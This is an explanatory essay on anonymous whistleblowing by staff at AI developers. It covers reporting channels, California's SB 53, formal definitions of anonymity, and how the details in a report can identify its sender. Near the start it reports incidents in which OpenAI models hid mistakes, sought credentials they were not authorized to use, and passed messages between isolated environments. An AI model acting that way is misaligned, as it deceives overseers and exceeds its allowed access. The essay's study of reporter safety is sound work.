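# Anonymous Safety Reporting by AI Researchers and the Risk of Being Identified

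## Who reports safety concerns at AI developers, and what anonymity is meant to do

A safety reporter is someone who works at an AI developer, sees a danger and tells a person who could do something about it. The developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI systems. Reporters are typically researchers or engineers who train models, test them for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft or prepare them for release. Contractors see problems too, since the companies hire them for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults.

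Much of the evidence of safety problems at AI developers stays inside the company. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes cases in which OpenAI's models hid mistakes, looked for credentials they were not authorized to use, and passed messages between training environments that should have been isolated from each other. The earliest incident happened in October 2025, and hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known about it until the company chose to publish in September 2026.

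An employee who raises such a matter openly may risk losing money or a job. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. They also point to an OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. They argue that almost nobody could prove a connection between the two events, which OpenAI denies.

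Anonymity is meant to prevent retaliation, since an employer that does not know who sent a report has nobody to retaliate against. A law against retaliation helps only afterward, and only if the employer's motive can be shown in court. A confidential report gives less protection than an anonymous one, because its recipient knows the reporter's name and has only promised not to reveal it.

### The path of a report

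Under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026), a researcher who finds that a team skipped a safety test before releasing a model would first raise it with their manager, in a launch meeting, or elsewhere in their daily work. Everyone involved would therefore know who raised the concern. OpenAI prefers this route because, it says, settling a safety question takes a lot of context, and it expects managers to escalate concerns promptly.

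A researcher at OpenAI who does not want to be identified can use the Integrity Line, the company's hotline. It takes anonymous reports by voice or in writing and lets staff ask the reporter questions without learning their name. Employers often hire an outside firm to run such a line, receiving reports and passing them on. Inside OpenAI, the Compliance team manages it. When a report raises a safety concern, Compliance consults experts on the subject. It may conclude that the right people have made, or are making, the decision. Otherwise, it can escalate the concern to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not consider this process a formal investigation.

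If the report alleges that somebody intentionally broke a safety policy, OpenAI treats it as possible misconduct. The Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security team typically leads the investigation. An investigator collects documents, interviews those involved, discusses the findings with human resources and reports to the appropriate manager. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to give an update within 30 days.

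Many people may read a report during an investigation, and some of them may know the reporter. The experts best able to judge whether a skipped test mattered are likely to work near the person who noticed it. OpenAI lists leaks to the media as misconduct, so the people who investigate a researcher's complaint may also look for the sources of leaks.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, warns in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that reporting internally may increase the risk to the employee. It cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure leaves out employees who reported internally and came to no harm, so it does not show how likely retaliation is for any one employee. AIWI also advocates in this field, and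 one of its two leaders, Karl Koch, co-wrote the appeal to Congress.

The researcher may also report outside the company. OpenAI's policy allows staff to contact a government authority without telling the company first, and California's Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline that refers calls to the responsible agency. LawAI points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of California's AI safety law, that the state's external channels are not required to provide anonymity or confidentiality.

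A researcher could also report to an independent organization with technical knowledge and no stake in the company, but would have little assurance of protection. The general part of OpenAI's policy names only public authorities as outside recipients. In a statement accompanying the policy, OpenAI (2026) repeated that its confidentiality agreements forbid current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. AIWI runs a limited substitute called Third Opinion, through which insiders can put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information.

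All the electronic routes produce metadata, which is data about a message other than its content, such as when someone sent it, the device and network address they used, and who last edited an attached file. An unsigned report can still carry metadata that leads to a single laptop. OpenAI assures anonymous users of the Integrity Line that "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". Employees have to take this on trust, and the assurance covers only the line, not any records on the company's own computers.

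### The right-to-warn letter

The best-known demand for protections that don't rely on trust alone dates from June 2024. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that spring. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, it became public in May that he had refused the exit agreement, a Vox journalist revealed how widely OpenAI had used such agreements, and the company promised not to cancel anyone's equity. Over the following weeks, a group of current and former employees came together, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented them for free.

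On 4 June Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called on advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other vested benefits.
2. The company will help to provide "a verifiably anonymous process" through which present and past staff can report concerns about risks. The process is to reach three recipients: the company's board, regulators, and "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise".
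3. The company will support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former employees may take their concerns to the public as well as to those three recipients, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Under the fourth principle, the signatories accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Until then, they hold, employees remain free to take their concerns to the public. This gives a company that wants to protect its secrets its own reason to adopt the second principle and build a reporting channel that staff trust.

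Thirteen people signed the letter. Six of them withheld their names, of whom four were current OpenAI employees and two were former ones. No current OpenAI employee signed by name. The only named signatory still working at a developer the letter concerned was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

OpenAI's spokesperson answered by pointing to the Integrity Line, an anonymous channel the company had opened in April, about two months before. The signatories, most of whom worked or had worked at OpenAI, wanted a different kind of channel. One of them, William Saunders, explained the difference in a commentary.

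In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders starts from the view that "trust is a poor way to relate to any corporation". Leaders have an incentive to play down problems, and an employee with a serious concern may have reason to doubt the company's governance, since otherwise the normal channels would be enough. In Saunders's model case, an anonymous report goes at once to every board member, to an employee of a regulator if the subject falls within its remit, and to a technically trained person at a government body with expertise but no regulatory power. Saunders contrasts this with a phone line to a single board member who can identify the caller and suppress anything that might embarrass the company.

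Saunders also wants limits on reporters, who would be abusing the channel if they used it to pass on intellectual property unrelated to any concern, hoping it would leak. The independent organization would have a duty to the company to protect what it receives. Ideally, it would have enough standing to announce, without giving details, that it had received several confidential concerns about an issue and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly.

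Sending a report to everyone at once makes it much harder to suppress, but it also means more readers who might recognize the reporter or mishandle the text. Saunders does not address this risk or explain how to check that a process is anonymous. The commentary presents the principles as a direction for law and company policy, with the details still to be worked out.

### What California requires

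California turned part of the second principle into law. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It puts heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known company in that class.

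A large frontier developer must provide a reasonable internal process for covered employees to report concerns anonymously. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act's transparency rules. The developer must then send the reporter monthly updates and give its officers and directors a quarterly account of the disclosures and its responses.

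The monthly duty means that the company must be able to write to an anonymous reporter for as long as the matter stays open, and each exchange is another chance to reveal the reporter's identity by mistake. The quarterly duty prevents a compliance office from shelving a report, but it also sends the substance of the report to the company's leaders, who may include the person it is about. AIWI lists a separate escalation process for cases involving senior leadership among the act's requirements.

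"Covered employee" is defined narrowly as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) that leads to injury or loss of property. The definition excludes contractors, but nobody yet knows how many employees it covers. LawAI thinks that a broad reading could cover everyone who works on information security, while a strict one might cover only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. A strict reading would let fewer people use the reporting channel, so a reporter would have a smaller group to hide among.

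The subject matter is narrow too. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The incident must also be of certain kinds, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or escaping control. The researcher with the skipped test might struggle to show such a risk. If the company's published safety framework called for the test, it would be easier to report that the company had not followed the framework. That is a breach of the act, and California's general labor law protects any employee who reports a breach to the authorities or to a colleague with power to investigate.

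LawAI also found that an employee needs only good faith to use the act's anonymous channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation exists to be protected from retaliation. A covered employee may therefore use the channel properly, be identified, suffer retaliation and have no claim under the act's own retaliation clause. Even where the clause applies, the state can impose a fine of at most $10,000 per violation. The employee can also sue for damages, and the burden of proof then shifts to the employer. Anonymity may be the main protection for a researcher whose worry is well founded but whose evidence is incomplete.

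### What the developers promise

OpenAI has published the fullest policy. It opens the Integrity Line to all personnel, including contractors. AIWI reads this as covering every employee and commends it. This breadth helps anonymity, because using the channel reveals less about a person when more people are eligible to use it. AIWI also found that the policy does not commit OpenAI to monthly updates or to quarterly reports to officers and directors, though AIWI acknowledges that the company may do both in practice. Judged against the 2024 letter, the line is still an anonymous route to OpenAI's own Compliance team. The policy does not provide for sending reports simultaneously to a regulator or an independent body, or for an outside check on the claim about metadata.

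Other developers had published much less when AIWI surveyed them in January 2026. Anthropic had released a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and had committed to publishing its whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies. The Information reported that when AIWI campaigned for publication, one unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter. Outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished policy offers a sound anonymous channel.

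In September 2026 OpenAI added another route with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which commits the company to tracking, investigating and disclosing unintended behavior by its models. Any employee may flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams, according to Fried and Sabin. OpenAI discloses cases that are ready within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, while complex cases take longer. If reviewers decide against disclosing an incident, employees who disagree can escalate to senior leadership.

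Fried and Sabin mention no anonymous option, and the right of escalation seems meant for employees who have already argued the point in person. Staff who want to raise the same incident without giving their names can still use the Integrity Line. The framework is probably the better route for reporting an uncontroversial fault in a model, but it is less suited to a researcher who believes the safety team itself ignored a problem.

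Whichever channel the researcher chooses, leaving out their name removes only one clue to their identity. LawAI expects that companies will probably be able to work out who sent an internal report, especially if they let only covered employees use the channel, and notes that SB 53 does not explicitly bar them from trying. In the skipped-test example, the unsigned report still contains a fact that perhaps six people knew, in sentences that one of them wrote, and it reached Compliance on a particular evening from a particular machine. In the European appendix to its policy, OpenAI undertakes to shield both the reporter's identity and "information from which their identity may be directly or indirectly deduced", which could be most of the report in a team of six.

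## What "verifiably anonymous" can mean

A company that offers an "anonymous" reporting channel may be promising confidentiality, pseudonymity, anonymity or unlinkability, and these protect a reporter against different people. *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) sets out the standard vocabulary. It defines its terms from the perspective of an attacker, meaning anyone who wants to learn what the system hides. An attacker may act legally and even ethically. A compliance officer who tries to guess who wrote a report is an attacker in this sense.

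### Four promises

Under confidentiality, only the recipient knows who the reporter is. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig et al., 2013) calls this "identity confidentiality" and describes it as protection against eavesdroppers and intermediaries. A researcher who phones a compliance officer, gives their name and asks the officer to keep it secret has confidentiality as long as the officer stays silent.

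Pseudonymity means using an identifier other than a real name. For example, a hotline might give the researcher a case number and a password, so that an investigator can post questions and the researcher can log in to answer them. Some arrangement like this is hard to avoid because, as Pfitzmann and Hansen write, anonymity without any identifier "would prevent any useful two-way communication". California's monthly updates to anonymous reporters depend on one. The term "pseudonymity" doesn't specify who can connect the number to the person. It may be only the researcher, or the operator may also be able to because it checked the researcher's employee login before issuing the number. In the second case, the operator is what Pfitzmann and Hansen call an identity broker, a party that knows who holds each pseudonym and will disclose the holder's identity under agreed conditions.

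Pfitzmann and Hansen define a reporter as anonymous if the attacker cannot sufficiently identify them within a set of people, called the anonymity set. For example, if any of the fifteen people at a launch meeting could have sent an unsigned message about a skipped safety test, the sender is anonymous in this sense. They chose the word "sufficiently" because anonymity comes in degrees, and different uses may call for different thresholds.

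Unlinkability means that an observer can't tell whether two things, such as two reports, are related. Suppose the researcher reports the skipped test in March and, in June, a weakness in the storage of model weights. Fifteen people could have known about the test and twenty about the storage, but only three about both. Anyone who concludes that one person wrote both reports can therefore narrow the candidates from fifteen or twenty to three. A reused case number would reveal the connection at once, and a repeated grammatical error might too. Pfitzmann and Hansen therefore rate a new pseudonym for every transaction as the safest kind, though a reporter who changes pseudonyms during a case can no longer show that they are the same person.

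For most of their definitions, Pfitzmann and Hansen assume that the attacker learns nothing about the sender from the content of the message. That assumption suits the study of communication networks, where the attacker is often someone watching encrypted traffic, but it fails for safety reports because somebody has to read them. An engineer who shows that a channel delivers messages anonymously hasn't shown whether a message's content could identify its author.

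### Measuring an anonymity set

The anonymity set depends on what the attacker knows, and it can only shrink as the attacker learns more. People who join the company after the report was sent do not enlarge it. In *Quantifying and Measuring Anonymity*, Murdoch (2013) gives the example of a whistleblower who leaks documents about bribery through an anonymous communication system with a million users that day. The company compares those users with the people who had access to the documents, and perhaps only a handful are in both groups. Murdoch contrasts this with encryption, where a slightly longer key adds little work for the user and makes an attack exponentially harder. Nobody can add colleagues to a safety team as easily, so anonymity has a small margin of safety.

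Even a correct count of the candidates can mislead, since an investigator rarely suspects them all equally. Serjantov and Danezis, in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, proposed measuring the whole distribution of suspicion with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability the attacker assigns to a given person having sent the message, and the sum runs over everyone in the set. The result is the number of bits of information the attacker still needs to identify the sender with certainty. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when the attacker considers both answers equally likely.

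Few people think in bits, but entropy can be converted back into a number of people. Andersson and Lundin, in *On the Fundamentals of Anonymity Metrics*, do this by calculating 2^H, the effective size of the set. It equals the true headcount when the attacker suspects everyone equally, and falls to 1 when the attacker is certain. Tóth, Hornák and Vajda, in *Measuring Anonymity Revisited*, argue that users care instead about the chance that an attacker will attribute a message to them. They measure the worst case, the highest probability that the attacker assigns to anyone.

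If each of the fifteen people at the launch meeting is equally likely to have sent the report, the entropy is log₂ 15, or 3.9 bits. If one of them argued for the test at the meeting, the investigator might put the odds on that person at 50% and split the rest equally among the other fourteen, at 1/28 each. The entropy is then ½ × log₂ 2 + 14 × (1/28) × log₂ 28, which is 0.5 + 2.4, or 2.9 bits. The effective size is about 7.5, even though the investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that the person who spoke up sent the report.

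| How suspicion falls | People in the set | Entropy (bits) | Effective size | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally on fifteen people | 15 | 3.9 | 15 | 6.7% |
| Half on one person, the rest on fourteen others | 15 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 50% |
| Half on one person, the rest on a hundred others | 101 | 4.3 | 20 | 50% |
| Equally on fourteen, after the main suspect is cleared | 14 | 3.8 | 14 | 7.1% |

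The case with 101 people comes from Tóth and colleagues. Measured by entropy, it is safer than a case with fifteen equally likely suspects, but the main suspect is no better off than before. A company that opens its channel to thousands of employees therefore protects a reporter only to the extent that those employees could plausibly have written the report.

*Does Additional Information Always Reduce Anonymity?* (Diaz, Troncoso and Danezis, 2007) warns that entropy can rise when the attacker learns something, as the last row illustrates. Suppose the main suspect turns out to have been on leave and out of contact. The investigator now has one candidate fewer, but the entropy has risen from 2.9 to 3.8 bits. The real reporter, who is among the remaining fourteen, has become twice as likely a suspect. A weak channel can also hurt people other than the reporter, since an employer that had punished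 its main suspect would have punished the wrong person.

A limit on the highest probability is a stronger guarantee than a large effective size. Tóth and colleagues prove that if nobody attracts more than, for example, 10% of the suspicion, the effective size must be at least ten, whereas a large effective size puts no useful limit on the risk to any one person. But the highest probability is the right measure only for an attacker who can pursue one suspect. Murdoch compares two sets of twenty people with the same entropy. In the first, one person carries 50% of the suspicion, and in the second, five people share 86% of it. An attacker who can investigate only one person succeeds 50% of the time against the first set and 17% against the second. An attacker who can investigate five people succeeds 61% and 86% of the time. A security team that can quietly search five laptops may be the second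 kind of attacker.

In *Measuring Re-identification Risk*, Carey, Dick and colleagues (2023) express the risk as the probability that an attacker names the right person, rather than in bits. In an experiment with a large dataset of the songs people had listened to, they put this risk at about 1% when the attacker sees four samples per user. But their upper limits on risk hold only in a "closed world", where the analyst can describe all the information the attacker has. An office is not a closed world, because no analyst can list everything a manager remembers, such as who looked unhappy in a meeting. Any percentage for a real team is therefore an estimate, and it probably understates the risk.

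### Against whom

Because anonymity is relative to an attacker, a promise of it means little until the company says whom it covers. The developers of SecureDrop, open-source software through which news organizations receive documents from anonymous sources, publish such a list. SecureDrop's *Threat Model* describes each adversary by what it can do: an Internet provider can record all of a customer's traffic, for example, while a state can also plant hardware and exploit unknown flaws. User error is on the list too. For a reporter at an AI developer, the main adversaries are nearer to hand:

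- A manager knows who attended which meeting and who has complained before, but usually can't search computer logs.
- The security team runs the company's laptops, accounts and network, and may be able to examine many people's records without their noticing.
- A hotline company receives the report and may see the network address it came from. It knows little about who works on what.
- A regulator may know the reporter's name or be able to guess it. It has little motive to retaliate, but the company can see what it does next.
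- A court starts with no information of its own and may be able to order any of the others to hand over theirs.

A regulator can inadvertently expose a whistleblower by acting on a report. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) describes an employee who reports in confidence to an independent auditor, which soon afterward investigates the employer. The employer never sees the report, but it sees the investigation, and if only a few employees had the relevant information, it can guess who reported.

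Adversaries can also combine what they know. A hotline company might see that a report arrived at 9:40 p.m. from one of the developer's network addresses, which doesn't identify anyone by itself. But the developer's security team could look up who was using that address at that time. Together, the two could identify a reporter who was anonymous to each of them separately.

SecureDrop's developers assume that the organization hosting the system wants to protect its sources and will resist requests to identify them. They also assume that the source's computer is free of malware. A newspaper may well meet the first condition. If an AI company hosted the software for its own staff, they would have to trust the employer they were reporting, and they might be using a laptop that the employer monitors.

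### Who can check

A reporter can check only their own end of the channel. They can see whether the form requires an employee login and whether it works from a personal device through Tor, a relay network that hides where a connection comes from. If it does, the connection itself doesn't reveal the reporter's IP address to the hotline company or the security team. The reporter still has to trust that the site and the Tor software are genuine, and can't see what the operator stores, who reads the report or what a court might later obtain.

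An outside auditor can examine the system behind a reporting form, within an agreed scope and at a particular time. In February 2026 the security firm X41 D-Sec examined the source code of a new SecureDrop application for journalists' computers and found four vulnerabilities. According to its *Review of SecureDrop Workstation* (2026), fixes for two of them had to wait for a later change to the protocol, the rules by which the server and the journalist's computer communicate. Only an attacker who had already broken into part of the journalist's system could use these two to tamper with documents on their way between source and journalist. The review is useful evidence about security against intruders, but it cannot establish how a given newsroom handles what it receives. For a company hotline, an auditor would also need to examine the operator's logs, contracts and staff access before vouching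 for anonymity against the operator. Readers would then have to trust the auditor's competence and independence from whoever paid for the audit.

The public can inspect open-source software to see whether it records network addresses, so a developer who added a hidden log would risk discovery. Open code is a weaker check on the people who run the software, because the public cannot see whether the server uses the published code. SecureDrop's page on 7ASecurity's *SecureDrop Security Audit* (2024) describes the system as recording only the date and time of a transfer. But SecureDrop's threat model, written for version 0.3, warns that an attacker with administrator access to the main server can change the software, watch sources type their secret codenames, and read submissions held in memory for up to 24 hours.

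A mathematical proof can cover every attack within a stated model, including attacks nobody has thought of. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) presents a new protocol designed for servers that a newsroom rents from a cloud company, which someone could force to reveal what it holds. The protocol encrypts messages all the way between source and journalist. The researchers used the Tamarin prover, a computer program, to check whether an attacker could defeat the protocol by intercepting, replaying or recombining messages, assuming the encryption is unbreakable. They then used game-based proofs to analyze the encryption itself, showing that an attacker who wins a precisely defined game would also have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

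A proof that a reporting system delivers messages without revealing the sender to its operator offers the best protection against a hotline company or a court, because the company cannot disclose information it never had, even under a court order. The protection depends on correctly written software, uncompromised devices and a threat model that includes the real threats. A manager could still recognize the incident described in the report. Cryptographers can likewise prove that a ring signature shows only that some member of a listed group signed a message, but a list of six names still narrows the reporter to six people.

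Richter and Kusner prove a limit on how much the auditor's choice of targets can help a company work out whether any one report was filed. The limit holds if the auditor chooses partly at random, in a way that satisfies a standard called differential privacy. They cautiously assume that the company knows almost everything else. Reporters must still trust the auditor with their reports, and the limit weakens with each further report from the same person.

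### Where the right-to-warn demand fits

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asks for a "verifiably anonymous process" without saying who should verify it. Saunders comes closest to naming a verifier, writing that "employees and the public" should be able to tell whether companies broadly respect the letter's principles. On that reading, neither a company's own assurance nor an audit whose results stay private is enough.

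The letter's three recipients also complicate the promise. A board member who has met the safety team might narrow an unsigned report to six people, while a regulator may know only that it came from someone at a company of thousands. If the two share what they know, the regulator can also narrow it to those six. The table compares the demand with the four simpler promises.

| Promise | Adversaries it can hold against | Adversaries it cannot hold against | Who can verify it |
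|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Manager, security team | The recipient, and a court that can compel the recipient | Nobody in advance; the reporter may find out when it fails |
| Pseudonymity | Investigators who see only a case number | Anyone able to connect the number to a name, and a court that can compel them | The reporter, for what the form asks; an outside auditor, for what the operator stores |
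| Anonymity of delivery | Hotline company, regulator, and a court seeking the operator's records | A manager who recognizes the content; the security team, if the reporter used a work device | An outside auditor, readers of open code and a mathematical proof, each for part of the system |
| Unlinkability of two reports | Recipients who compare identifiers and connection records | Anyone who notices the same style or overlapping knowledge | An auditor or a proof, for the identifiers; nobody, for the text |
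| The right-to-warn demand: anonymity toward the board, regulators and an independent organization | The company above all, and both outside recipients | Any recipient who can infer the author from the facts | Employees and the public, on Saunders's reading, probably through published audits and open code |

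## How the facts in a report narrow down who sent it

A safety report needs specific facts before anyone can act on it, and each fact rules out anyone who could not have known it. If the report gives a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities, the sender must have known that score. The date of a training run or a remark from a meeting rules out more people. An investigator who compares these facts with what each employee knew may be able to identify the sender before checking any access logs.

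Sometimes a reader recognizes someone in anonymous data without trying. UKAN's *Building disclosure scenarios* (2020), guidance on the risks of releasing data about people, calls this "spontaneous recognition". Its example is a sixteen-year-old widower with a baby. That combination is so rare that a neighbor would recognize him in a table without names. A manager who reads an anonymous report about a flaw in an evaluation may recognize the sender in the same way.

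### An invented example

In an invented example, the compliance team at an AI developer with 3,000 staff receives an unsigned report that the company misread an evaluation result before releasing a model. Forty people had access to the evaluation. The report also describes how the team handled the result in one particular week, when only fifteen of the forty were on the project. One of the fifteen, Robin, had already raised the point in a meeting.

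Before considering the meeting, an investigator has no reason to suspect any of the fifteen more than the others, so each has a probability of 1/15. Suppose the investigator then judges that what happened at the meeting is fourteen times as probable if Robin sent the report as it is if any one of the colleagues did. The reasoning might be that people often raise a concern openly before they report it anonymously. Bayes' rule combines the starting probabilities with this new evidence:

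P(Robin sent it | meeting) = P(meeting | Robin sent it) × P(Robin sent it) / Σ P(meeting | i sent it) × P(i sent it)

The sum runs over all fifteen people. If L is the probability of the evidence when a given colleague sent the report, then it is 14L when Robin did:

(14L × 1/15) / (14L × 1/15 + 14 × L × 1/15) = 14/28 = 50%

The fourteen colleagues share the other 50%, which gives each of them 1/28, or 3.6%.

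| What the investigator knows | People who fit | Probability for the likeliest person |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on the staff sent the report | 3,000 | 0.03% |
| The sender had access to the evaluation | 40 | 2.5% |
| The sender was on the project that week | 15 | 6.7% |
| Robin had already raised the point | 15 | 50% |

The meeting didn't rule anyone out, but it made Robin more than seven times as likely to be the sender. With n people and a ratio of r, the probability that the main suspect sent the report is r / (r + n − 1). The ratio is the weakest part of the calculation because the investigator has to guess it. A ratio of 5 would give Robin a probability of 26%, and a ratio of 50 would give 78%.

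Few managers would write any of this down, but many would reach a similar answer by intuition. Carey and colleagues prove that an attacker who initially suspects everyone equally and has full information does best by always naming the person most likely to have produced the evidence. Here, the attacker would name Robin and be wrong half the time.

### Why researchers are easier to identify than salespeople

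Suppose 400 salespeople all use the same script, and one of them reports anonymously that it misleads customers. The report reveals almost nothing about which of them sent it, because any of them could have noticed the problem.

A reporter on a research team is much easier to identify. Team members have narrow specialisms, and UK Data Service's *Disclosure Assessment* counts a specialized profession as an indirect identifier, a detail that can help identify someone without naming them. Companies often grant access to sensitive projects person by person, so a list of the forty may already exist. Researchers also argue about their work, so they know one another's opinions. And few people may be able to understand the problem. For example, perhaps only someone who builds evaluations would notice that a model scored low because the team had prompted it badly.

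Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff normally discuss safety concerns openly first, so a researcher who later uses the anonymous line will often be in Robin's position.

*Whistleblower policies* (2019), a draft guide for companies from Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, says that a company's whistleblower protection officer should tell reporters about the risk of being identified. People may guess who reported if that person had mentioned considering a report, was one of very few with access to the information, or had learned it in confidence. All three could easily be true of one member of a small safety team.

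Under California's SB 53, the legal ground a reporter chooses can narrow the group further. According to LawAI, any employee can most likely use the act's anonymous channel to report a violation, but only "covered employees" can use it to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

Suppose six of the fifteen, including Robin, are covered employees. If the report alleges a catastrophic danger but no violation, and the company accepts such reports only from covered employees, Robin's probability rises to 14/19, or 74%. If the report alleges that the company broke its published safety framework, all fifteen remain possible senders and Robin's probability stays at 50%. Alleging a danger without a violation is a much weaker clue at a company that lets everyone report anything, as OpenAI does. But a reporter who mentions being a covered employee, perhaps to claim the act's protection, reveals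 the same information at any company.

In Canadian parliamentary proceedings recorded on openparliament.ca, a witness explains that small organizations, "where it would be easy for someone's identity to be found", do not have to set up an internal process for disclosures. SB 53 instead sets its thresholds by computing power and revenue, so a developer that meets them must offer the reporting channel even if only a small team knows the facts.

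### Evidence on how few facts it takes

Studies of whole populations suggest that a few ordinary facts can be enough to identify someone. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (Krsek, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman in the United States, who could be any of about 170 million people. If she adds that she plays tennis, she could be any of about 11 million. The paper also cites earlier findings that three demographic attributes can identify about 83% of Americans, and fifteen can identify 99.98%. A reporter at an AI developer is one of thousands, so even fewer facts may identify them, provided that those facts distinguish one employee from another.

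A safety report resembles an interview about someone's work. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a language model to pick out 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work. A second model searched the web for the publications, and Li checked its highest-confidence matches by hand and confirmed six. Some of the publications were theses or dissertations, which have only one author and so identified the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

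Li attributes the matches to the specialist terms, niche problems and distinctive contributions that scientists mention when describing their projects. In several interviews, the scientist revealed the project gradually while answering follow-up questions. Anonymous reporters face the same risk when a hotline lets investigators question them. If the reporter in the invented example answered a question with a detail that only Robin and seven others had seen, the probability that Robin sent the report would rise from 50% to 14/21, or 67%.

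The success rate was much lower across all 1,250 interviews, most of which were not with scientists. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reported 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counted 53 interviews traced to either one person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. All these attackers relied on language models and public information. An employer also knows about its unpublished projects and who worked on them, so it could probably identify the sender of a detailed report more than 3.4% of the time.

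Removing names may not help much. Wen and Li also generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages, so they could check each guess. When they masked names and similar identifiers in a sample of the interviews that AI systems had traced, at least one system still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the average success rate, although several systems treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors. A safety reporter can hardly use this defense, because false details would mislead the people who have to fix the problem.

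Employers who run staff surveys commonly withhold results for groups below a minimum size, often five to ten people. This stops a manager from inferring one person's answers from a group average. But it does little to protect people who write comments, and the UK Data Service lists word-for-word survey answers as another indirect identifier. The Service recommends combining counts with local knowledge, and gives the example of a single house with solar panels in a small village. The group of fifteen in the invented example would pass most minimum-size rules, yet there would still be a 50% chance that Robin sent the report.

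Many AI researchers seem to doubt that internal channels will protect them. In *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI reports that many of the current and former insiders it interviewed did not know, understand or trust their companies' reporting systems. One found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". That discomfort is reasonable, since colleagues may remember who asked about the hotline shortly before a report arrived. Insiders who talk to a whistleblower support group may be more distrustful than most, so the interviews do not establish how common this view is.

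Reporters can also trust a promise of anonymity too much. Krsek and colleagues cite research showing that people disclose more when they feel anonymous. A company that promises anonymity without warning that the facts in a report can identify its sender may therefore encourage a reporter to include details that give them away. In their own study, Krsek and colleagues showed 44 Reddit users comic strips about people who see an estimate of how many others share the details in their post. The participants then imagined what would happen next. In 79 of their 132 stories, the character avoided being identified. These outcomes were imaginary, so they are weak evidence about what a worried researcher would do.

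### Whether wide sharing protects the reporter

When a company shares documents widely, hundreds of people could have sent any given report, provided they had read the document by then, could see the problem in it, and would have cared enough to report it. Suppose 400 employees had read the evaluation results in the invented example. If each of the other 399 were as likely to have sent the report as one of Robin's quiet teammates, Robin's probability would fall to 14/413, or 3.4%.

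But people outside the project are less likely to notice the flaw. Suppose each of the 385 outside readers is only a twentieth as likely to have sent the report as a quiet teammate. Together they have a weight of about 19, compared with 14 for Robin and 14 for the rest of the team, so Robin's probability is 14/47, or about 30%. Adding the outside readers lowers Robin's probability, but much less than it would if each were as likely as a quiet teammate to have sent the report.

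The protection disappears if the report includes something that was not in the document, such as which manager dismissed the result in a team discussion. That detail rules out the outside readers, and the probability that Robin sent the report returns to 50%. A reporter who relies on wide sharing can therefore include only what was widely shared, which may leave out the most important evidence. Developers also have good security reasons to limit access to their most sensitive work, where a safety problem may matter most.

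### When suspicion is enough to do harm

Another reply is that suspicion is not proof, which matters wherever an employer has to justify its actions. In an ordinary civil case, a party must usually show that its claim is more likely true than not, and a 50% probability falls just short of that. An employer that had to prove Robin sent the report could not do so from these facts alone.

Most American technology companies employ people "at will", which means that either side can generally end the job without giving a reason, so a company doesn't have to prove anything before it acts. AIWI notes that at-will terms typically preserve full management discretion. Retaliation for a protected report may still be illegal, but the motive is especially hard to show when the harm is not being invited to something or being passed over for a project.

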